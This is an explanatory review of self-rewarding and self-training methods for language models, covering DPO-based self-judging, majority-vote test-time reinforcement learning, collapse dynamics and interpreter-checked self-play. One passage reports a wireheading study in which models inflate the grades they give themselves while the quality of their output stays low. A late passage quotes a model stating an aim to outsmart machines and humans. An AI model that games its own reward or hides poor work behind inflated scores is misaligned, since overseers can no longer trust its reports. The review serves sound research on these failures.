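1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer three times against five written criteria, and the system averages the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt form a training pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. The model trains to prefer the first answer to the second, and the trained model begins the next round.

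The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts, so the loop was not completely closed. Anthropic's Claude 2 also compared successive versions of the model during each round to decide when to stop training.

### Direct preference optimisation

The fourth step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward implied by the KL-penalty solution, which is β log [π(y)/ρ(y)] plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared, and puts it into the usual preference formula:

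P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

Δ = β log [π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)]

Training adjusts the policy to raise P. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one gives a Δ of 0.14, which raises P from 50 to 53.5 per cent.

### Results of three iterations

Yuan and colleagues count the seed training as the first iteration, so the third model has been through two rounds of self-rewarding. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also checked how often the models ranked pairs of answers the same way people had.

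| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed data only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became slightly better at judging without any new examples of judging, perhaps because it had become better at following instructions in general. But most of its judging skill came from the seed data. A version trained only on the human-written answers agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. Adding the seed evaluations raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds raised it by another three.

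The growth in length makes the win rates harder to interpret, because judges often rate longer answers more highly. Yuan and colleagues did not separate the effect of length from gains in quality. They also ran only three iterations in a single setting, did no safety evaluation, and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

A judge's bias can shorten answers too. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a model judge chose the shorter answer in about two thirds of the pairs examined, and DPO made the policy's answers too short. Adding a small term that directly rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to the chosen answers corrected the length, but a larger term also removed the conversational style the training was meant to teach.

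### Scores as rankings and as rewards

In the self-rewarding loop, scores matter only for ranking answers, so giving every answer a 5 would leave no pairs to train on.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to perform a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1, with the grade as the reward. On summarisation, Llama's grades rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. When that overlap was the reward instead, quality was about 0.20.

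This result follows from the set-up, because training adjusted the grades as well as the answers, so a model could earn the full reward by always grading itself 1. When the models still graded themselves but the grades did not affect the reward, inflation on summarisation fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. The remaining 0.55 was ordinary overconfidence. Inflating grades didn't always stop a model from doing the task, since Mistral still got 75 per cent of simple arithmetic problems right.

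Yuan and colleagues saw a different failure when they left out the seed evaluations. The model sometimes ignored the scoring format, and its scores tended to converge to 4. The two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs from the same number of prompts. The model still improved, but less than the version that had learned from the seed evaluations.

### How the loop runs down

Even when the scores differ, the answers may become too similar for the model to learn much from them. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them also became more alike.

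The DPO gradient shows why this matters. For one pair, training changes the model's weights in proportion to

β × (1 − P) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make answer y more likely. At the start of a round, the policy is the same as its reference model, so P is one half. The size of the update then depends on the difference in the brackets. If the two answers are nearly the same, making one more likely and the other less likely requires nearly opposite changes, which cancel.

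Suppose the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θx), where x measures its useful detail and θ is the model's only weight. The difference in brackets is then x for the chosen answer minus x for the rejected one. If these x values are 9 and 1, the update is proportional to 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.4. Once the model's best and worst answers have x values of 9.5 and 9, the update is proportional to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 16 times smaller.

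Wang and colleagues prove a general version, in which the difference in the brackets shrinks to zero as the model's representations of the two answers converge. Similar scores alone would not have this effect, because two equally good answers can be very different. Training on them would still change the model, but in a direction that has little to do with quality. In the experiment, learning slowed but did not stop. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by about five points in each of the first two rounds, and by 1.4 and 2.6 points in the next two.

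### Anchored rejection

Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they call *anchored rejection*, is to keep the initial model as a source of bad answers. For each prompt, the current model and the initial one write seven answers each, and the current model scores all 14. The chosen answer is the highest-scoring of the current model's seven. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all 14, so it can come from either model.

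For example, suppose the current model's answers score between 4.2 and 4.8, and the initial model's worst answer scores 2.5. Anchored rejection then widens the score gap in the training pair from 0.6 to 2.3.

The full method has a second stage that looks for better chosen answers. It trains a temporary model on the anchored pairs, lets that model write seven more answers, and uses the best of them if the current model scores it higher than its own best. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Each round therefore requires two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of the full method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0:

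| Method | Rounds | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0 | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| Anchored rejection only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Full method | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

With the same number of training runs, anchored rejection alone provided nearly all of the improvement in the unadjusted win rate. The full method's advantage over self-rewarding varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B had a win rate of 35.9 per cent with the full method and 18.1 per cent with self-rewarding, but Llama 3.1 70B gained less than one point.

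The initial model preserves the contrast between good and bad answers, but it gives no information about which answers people prefer. The current model still does the scoring, and if it favours long answers, it will easily reject short ones from the initial model. Average length rose from 1,324 to 2,063 characters with the full method, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of self-rewarding. The adjusted win rates suggest that length explains only part of the improvement.

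Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge. With this judge, ordinary self-rewarding reached a win rate of 28.94 per cent, about as high as with anchored rejection. But the length-adjusted win rate was only 19.59 per cent, no better than with self-judging.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

The original loop trains the model to write answers but does not directly train it to judge them. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added a third role, in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The model then trains on those choices with DPO. To limit growth in answer length, they also chose the shortest answer among those scoring near the top and rejected the longest among those scoring near the bottom.

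The method raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. That includes a first step of training on seed evaluations, which is the starting point here:

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, with judge training | Trained judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
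| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 63.0% |

Both methods used the length control. Self-rewarding levelled off at about 35 per cent, while the version with judge training was still improving in the fourth round. However, its judge's agreement with human rankings was the same at the end as at the start. Wu and colleagues suggest that later judges had adapted to the model's own answers and so did worse on answers written by people. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the original model's answers did improve.

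The model's judgments also showed clear signs of drift. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the higher one 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent after one round of training. Training on these choices raised the average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving less room to tell good answers apart. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that its growing biases hindered further improvement in the third.

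### Learning less from unstable rankings

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses pairs of answers that are equally good. The model must still label one answer as better, and training then treats that arbitrary choice as certain. The method makes the labels less certain when the model's rankings change between rounds.

Small models judged poorly when asked for written verdicts, so CREAM scores an answer by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the initial one. This is DPO's own measure of reward. The current model and its predecessor each rank five answers to every prompt. If they agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs, the consistency C is 0.8. The training loss is then

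C × (loss for preferring the chosen answer) + (1 − C) × (loss for preferring the rejected answer)

This loss is lowest when P equals C. At C = 0.8, training stops pushing the two answers apart once Δ reaches log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With an ordinary label, C is 1 and there is no such limit. At C = 0.5, the best Δ is 0, so training favors neither answer. But CREAM uses one average C for the whole round, so it softens the labels of clear and doubtful pairs equally.

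Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, common sense and mathematics. These are the averages for Llama 3:

| Rounds of self-training | Plain loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

CREAM also levelled off, but it did not collapse as the plain loop did. Because CREAM was not trained on the answer keys, this result is good evidence that softer labels can protect accuracy.

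Consistency between two versions of a model is not an anchor, because both may make the same mistake. With the weaker Llama 2, two rounds of CREAM, which relies on this consistency, raised accuracy only from 49.4 to 50.5 per cent. A loop that used a separate reward model with access to the correct answers reached 59.4 per cent.

### A proof of convergence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theoretical explanation for the loop's success. In their version, the model gives no written verdict. Its reward for an answer is the log-probability it already assigns to that answer, and the current model is the reference for the next round. If we ignore sampling error, the solution for a KL penalty gives

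π_next(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer a probability of 50 per cent, the right answer 30 per cent and another wrong answer 20 per cent. Over three rounds, the first wrong answer rises to 66, 87 and then 98 per cent, while the right answer falls to 24, 11 and then 2 per cent, so the process converges on the wrong answer. Training on majority votes has a similar effect.

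The theorem covers learning from n sampled pairs in each round, with a weak KL penalty. It makes three main assumptions:

- The available models include the best policy for the training objective.
- In every round, the model gives its most likely answer to each prompt a probability of at least c.
- The log-probability of that answer exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ.

Fu and colleagues then bound the share of prompts for which, after T rounds, the model still gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

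1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

κ₀ measures how uncertain the initial model is, as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the loop overcoming a poor start. After only one round, the failure rate can be as high as roughly √(κ₀/n) in hard cases.

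Their definitions weaken this explanation. The minimum probability c also applies to the initial model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

The bound is also loose for long answers. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With c at that value, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the bound falls below 1 only when each round has about 15 million pairs, again ignoring constants.

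The theorem concerns the model's confidence in its own top answer. It does not guarantee that this answer is correct or that people would prefer it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model self-consistent and do not aim to fit outside preferences. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the reward is still the model's own probability.

### Measurements by people and answer keys

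Testing whether self-rewarding improves answers therefore requires outside measurements, and most of the reported gains are in win rates judged by GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These judges are separate from the trained model but may share its biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

In a small human evaluation, Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Against a model trained only on the human-written answers, the first iteration won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 46 per cent, while the third won 66 per cent and lost 18 per cent. These results support GPT-4's judgements, but the researchers were the only human judges, and they could have favoured longer answers too.

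Tests with known answers showed no such improvement. Between the first and third iterations, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on grade-school mathematics and from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent on difficult science questions. It stayed at about 69 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts were mostly unrelated to these tasks.

The anchored-rejection experiments produced small gains on tasks with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53.0 per cent to 55.0 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding and to 56.3 per cent with the full method. On a set of 164 programming problems, the full method solved about four more than ordinary self-rewarding.

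*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares self-judging with other ways of ranking a model's answers. DPO on a strong judge's rankings raised accuracy by 7.7 points, while the model's own rankings raised it by 1.5 points and random ones changed almost nothing. On grade-school mathematics, the model's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the strong judge's. Using the model's own scores with another training method, which learns from the full ranking instead of only the best and worst answers, reduced accuracy to well below its starting level.

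## Rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers

A model that grades its own answers needs some skill as a judge. Questions with a short final answer, such as a number, allow a simpler signal. The model solves the same problem many times, and a program counts which answer comes up most often. This answer is usually right more often than a single attempt, so it can serve as a pseudo-label.

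### Majority votes as labels

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version *test-time reinforcement learning*, because the model trains on the very problems that will test it, without seeing their answers. Each problem goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
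3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model votes again when the problem comes round.

The learning method is usually GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers agree, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

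A vote between two possible answers shows where this leads. If each attempt is right with probability p, the right answer wins a three-way vote with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The right answer wins 65 per cent of votes when p is 0.6, but only 35 per cent when p is 0.4. At p = 0.6, a right attempt matches the majority unless both other attempts are wrong, so its average reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A wrong attempt earns 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 on average, so training makes the right answer more likely. At p = 0.4 these rewards are reversed, and training makes the right answer less likely. The average reward for a right attempt minus that for a wrong one is 2p − 1, which is positive above p = 0.5 and negative below it, so training pushes each question's p further from 0.5.

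More votes make the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. With 101 votes, the right answer wins about 98 per cent of the time if each vote is right with probability p = 0.6, and about 2 per cent of the time if p = 0.4. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates chance errors from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Chance errors shrink exponentially as votes are added, but when the most likely answer is wrong, extra votes only make it more likely to win. Without outside evidence, the votes can't be used to tell a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

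### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues reported large improvements for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They trained it separately on each test:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard school competition) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier school competition) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

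On average, a single answer from the model after training was more accurate than a majority vote over 64 of its answers before training, so the model did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers. On MATH-500, the method worked nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same problems. It helped less on harder problems. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest.

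The method can work with poor labels partly because a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. Suppose ten attempts at a problem are all wrong, three of them give 12, and the other seven each give a different answer. The pseudo-label is 12, but the seven other wrong answers correctly receive 0. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37 per cent of problems, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right.

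That second figure makes the method look better than it is. In the example, 70 per cent of the rewards are correct, but all three attempts that training makes more likely are wrong.

### Collapse onto a single answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried the same reward on larger training sets. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. Its accuracy on three separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while agreement among its answers jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

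If a model gives the same answer on every attempt, each attempt gets the maximum reward of 1, whatever the question. That answer is as arbitrary as the constant c in the chain of two positions.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, looking for settings that would avoid the decline. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. With another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of rewards that matched the true answers fell almost to zero by step 200.

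They also tested rewards for confidence, which need no vote. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions too short, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it avoided both problems and performance declined more slowly.

With the batch size and number of steps held constant, He and colleagues saw no collapse when training on 32 or 128 problems, but training on 512 or more consistently failed. They also trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, agreement was approaching its maximum and its majority answers were all wrong, yet its accuracy on two separate competition tests had risen.

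*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of training set size. Ding finds that full collapse, in which agreement reaches its maximum as accuracy drops, happens only in training on many problems. Because all problems share the model's parameters, an update that favours the answer 0 on one problem can make 0 slightly more likely on others. Where the model's answers are still split, a few extra votes for 0 lead to more rewards for 0, which further raise its probability across problems. Training on a large enough set of problems can therefore produce a common answer, even though training on each problem alone would have produced different ones.

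In Ding's mathematical model, halving the strength of the link between problems roughly quadruples the number of problems needed for collapse. An experiment with a small neural network supports the mechanism. Removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

### Useful updates from wrong votes

The early success came even though many of the votes were wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that success depends on the combined update from a batch of problems, in which errors on different problems can cancel.

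Suppose each problem contributes 0.2 units in a useful direction shared by all the problems, plus an error of one unit in a random direction. For 25 problems, the useful parts add up to 5 units. The errors partly cancel and typically add up to √25, which is also 5. For 256 problems, the useful total is about 51 and the error is typically only 16. But if all the errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 256, about five times the useful total.

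Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of vote-based and true-answer updates in five models, calculating both updates from the same solutions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base, two true-answer updates from different halves of a batch had a similarity of 0.61, since much of each update is specific to the problems in its half. When one of the two updates used votes instead, the similarity was 0.60. After correcting for the noise from sampling different problems, they found no difference between the two average directions in any of the models.

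In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems compared. An update combining the vote-based rewards from the whole batch would still have made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of those problems. Nearly all of that benefit came from the other problems in the batch, as a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on it.

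The pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Reversing up to 30 per cent of the true rewards at random left the direction unchanged, but it was destroyed when the same share was reversed by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. Votes should therefore work badly when a model has the same misconception about many problems.

The comparison misses the problems where voting is most likely to do harm. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, scoring against the true answer gives them all 0 and produces no update, so there is no direction to compare, but voting may still reward the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues had to leave out 92 of the 256 problems in one batch because the attempts were either all right or all wrong.

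### Lock-in on individual problems

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which followed each problem through the training of three models. Across two tests, the models could already reliably solve 44.5 per cent of problems before training. They could solve another 21.6 per cent at first but got worse at them, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved.

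These categories make the method look somewhat worse than it is, because they don't count improvement on problems the model could already sometimes solve as learning. But they show damage that an average can hide. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, even though it got worse on 54 per cent of the problems. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, got worse on under 1 per cent of the same problems, mainly because it could already solve most of them.

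On problems that Llama eventually got wrong, the right answer received about 58 per cent of votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key: the majority answer changes often while votes are split among several answers, then stops changing shortly before accuracy falls. After that, a right answer that has lost its majority rarely regains it.

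Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how chance decides which answer wins. If two answers start close together, a few early votes can put either ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In one simulation with ten options and eight attempts per vote, the answer that began in second place won 30 per cent of the runs.

They then trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and considered an answer locked in once its probability reached 95 per cent. In runs continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook any of the 1,792 locked-in answers. They had predicted the winners before training, using each answer's starting probability and a measure of how a change to one answer affects the others. These predictions were better than a standard statistical model's, even though that model was fitted to the results afterwards. The study covers answers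 one token long, with every option known in advance, so long mathematical solutions may behave less predictably.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of single updates, while Lin and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues measured the outcomes for individual questions after many updates. An update can improve the model's answers to most problems in a batch while the model gets stuck on wrong answers to a few. This is more likely when training repeats the same problems, as in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, which went through the AIME problems 80 times. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail if such repetition lets errors accumulate. Even in their own experiment, the model trained on true answers ended with more accurate majority answers to new problems than the model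 trained on votes.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether voting can teach a model anything new. He and colleagues argue that it only amplifies what the starting model prefers. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, and it uses the KL-penalty solution, in which each round multiplies the odds of that answer by at most e^(1/β). In a related experiment with a confidence reward, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct on only three of them.

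That argument treats each problem in isolation, so it does not limit what a model can learn from other problems. Wilson and colleagues found that, on new problems, wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. He and colleagues trained a model on each of six problems where it mostly reinforced wrong solutions, and it still learned to solve two problems outside the training set.

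Results still depend heavily on the starting model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under voting also gained more from later training on true answers. He and colleagues propose using a short voting run to choose which model to train, because it needs no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training.

Wilson and colleagues find that errors cancel over many problems, whereas Ding, like He and colleagues, finds that many problems lead to collapse. These findings may be compatible, because errors cancel only while they are unrelated. In Ding's account, collapse begins when many problems start to favour the same answer, which gives their errors a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found no common direction at the checkpoints they examined, including steps 10 and 20 of one run, but collapse can take hundreds of steps. Tracking the errors until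 a run collapses would test whether the two accounts are compatible.

### Exploration bonuses

Rewarding variety can counter a model's tendency to converge on one answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, show that preventing collapse can take a smaller reward than reversing it.

Their simplest case has a single problem with n possible answers. Each answer earns the probability that another attempt would agree with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all the probabilities towards equality. Suppose the leading answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two forces balance when

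c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, there are three ranges:

| Strength c | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One answer takes over from almost any start |
| 0.1 to 0.28 | The result depends on the starting probabilities |
| Above 0.28 | The probabilities become equal from any start |

At c = 0.2, a leading answer that starts at 20 per cent falls back, because a strength of 0.18 would be enough to hold it there. If it has already reached 60 per cent, the same strength lets it grow to about 76 per cent. Reversing that lead would require c above 0.28. Exploration therefore needs less strength early, before one answer has pulled ahead.

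The required strength also depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This standard deviation shrinks as answers become more alike, so the division magnifies the reward for agreement. It also magnifies a bonus added beforehand, but not one added afterwards. Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus on rare answers, if added before the division, needs a strength of more than 1/log(G − 1) to prevent collapse, where G is the number of attempts (0.24 for 64 attempts). If added after the division, the bonus must be two to three times as large.

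In a test on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so it can't correct a wrong majority. Such exploration does keep the right answer available for some other check to find.

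### Abstaining when votes are split

In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ignore unreliable votes. They accept the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5 per cent of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 64 votes, the answer needs at least 24 and a lead of more than eight.

Weak majorities are especially harmful under GRPO. If a share f of the attempts receives the reward, each of those attempts gets a normalised reward of √((1 − f)/f). This is 0.5 when the rewarded answer has 80 per cent of the votes and 2 when it has 20 per cent, so the least certain labels have the strongest effect on each attempt that matches them. The method also penalises answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty.

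With 32 attempts per problem, abstaining raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 41.6 to 49.3 per cent. Most of that gain came from one test, Minerva, on which plain voting had broken down. On the other four tests, the average rose from 48.4 to 51.2 per cent. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the five-test average rose by 1.6 points, but accuracy on Minerva fell from 31.6 to 29.5 per cent.

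Abstaining removes doubtful labels but not confident mistakes, because a wrong answer with 80 per cent of the votes is still easily accepted. Lin and colleagues' remedy has the same limit. It reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives small rewards to minority answers with a sizeable share of the votes, and often skips problems where one answer has won out after a period of competition. The remedy lowered the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60 to 28 per cent. Neither method provides an anchor, because both use only the model's own answers.

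Storing the votes also interrupts the loop. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained against those fixed labels. Compared with repeated voting, training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. The labels could no longer drift, but, like a frozen target network, they contained only the learner's earlier estimates.

### Checking votes with a tool

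*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from outside the model. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and the solution passes if running the program gives the same answer. Passing solutions count for more in the vote. For example, if each counts as three votes, two passing solutions outweigh five that fail.

| Model | Test | Plain voting | Tool-checked voting |
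|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 61.6% | 63.3% |

The improvement is consistent but modest. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of five points is one and a half problems.

The computer's arithmetic is fixed and independent of the learner, but a language model writes the program with the solution in its input. If the solution is based on a misreading of the question, the program may repeat that misreading and confirm the wrong answer. The tool therefore anchors the calculation but not the interpretation of the problem.

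### Buying a few true labels

A small number of true answers can be useful even if the model never trains on them. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to those problems to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests, so stopping there preserved most of the gain, though it could not improve the model beyond that peak.

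In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead obtained true answers during training for the problems where those answers should help most. They first confirmed that wrong pseudo-labels from voting were the main cause of collapse. Training stayed stable when they removed every wrong pseudo-label, which requires knowing all the answers.

To decide which labels to buy, they compare the normalised rewards that GRPO would assign using the vote with those it would assign using the true answer. The distance between the two lists is the *corrective advantage gap*. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and four give the same wrong answer:

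| The other four attempts | Gap |
|---|---|
| Three right, one wrong | 5.3 |
| All wrong | 2.8 |

If the majority answer is right, a label would change nothing. A label helps most when some answers are right but outvoted, because training can then reward them. If every answer is wrong, a label can only stop the model from rewarding a mistake.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the practical method, CARE, estimates the gap instead. One small classifier predicts whether each vote is right. A second estimates the gap for the doubtful votes, and CARE gets labels for the problems with the largest estimates. It trains on those labels and the votes classified as likely right, and discards the remaining problems.

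The choice of which problems to label also mattered. In a preliminary experiment with the same limited budget, training still collapsed when Wang and colleagues chose problems at random or by the spread of answers, but not when they used the true gap. With labels for 20 per cent of the problems, CARE consistently outperformed plain voting on mathematics and logic across several model families and sizes. It also made up much of the difference between plain voting and training with every label.

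CARE aims for the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. A run that peaks and later collapses can still score well on that measure, and finding the peak requires some labelled problems.

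## Checking self-made training tasks with an outside program

CARE's true answers take effort to obtain, but for some problems a computer can supply them with almost none. If a language model writes a short program and chooses an input, running the program shows the correct output. The model can then practise predicting outputs without anyone writing the problems or marking the answers. The anchor is the *interpreter*, the software that runs the program. But the model still decides which programs to write, and some programs make bad problems.

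### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. The model proposes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter supplies the output. The model then has to work out one missing part:

- the output, given the program and the input
- an input that produces the output, given the program
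- the program, given a description and half of a set of example inputs and outputs (the interpreter tests the answer on the other half)

As solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. As problem-setter, it gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, it gets 0.75 for setting a problem that is solved in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one solved in six.

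This reward for difficulty could favour programs with no single correct output. If a program printed a random digit, a solver would match the recorded output about one time in ten, so the problem would earn a reward of about 0.9. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output on two runs. The two-run check would reject the random-digit program nine times out of ten.

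Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on three coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

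Self-made problems sometimes helped less than human-curated ones. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points with this method and 4.5 with one that used human-curated problems. Training the model to set problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve them, its average score fell by 1.4 points.

The interpreter checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. In one case, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

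### Separating the gate from the reward

In this loop, the interpreter determines which problems enter the training pool and supplies the true outputs used for rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested these two functions separately in *Survive or Collapse*, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that predicted the outputs of Python programs.

The entry check, which they call the *gate*, let a program into the pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response in a readable format entered.

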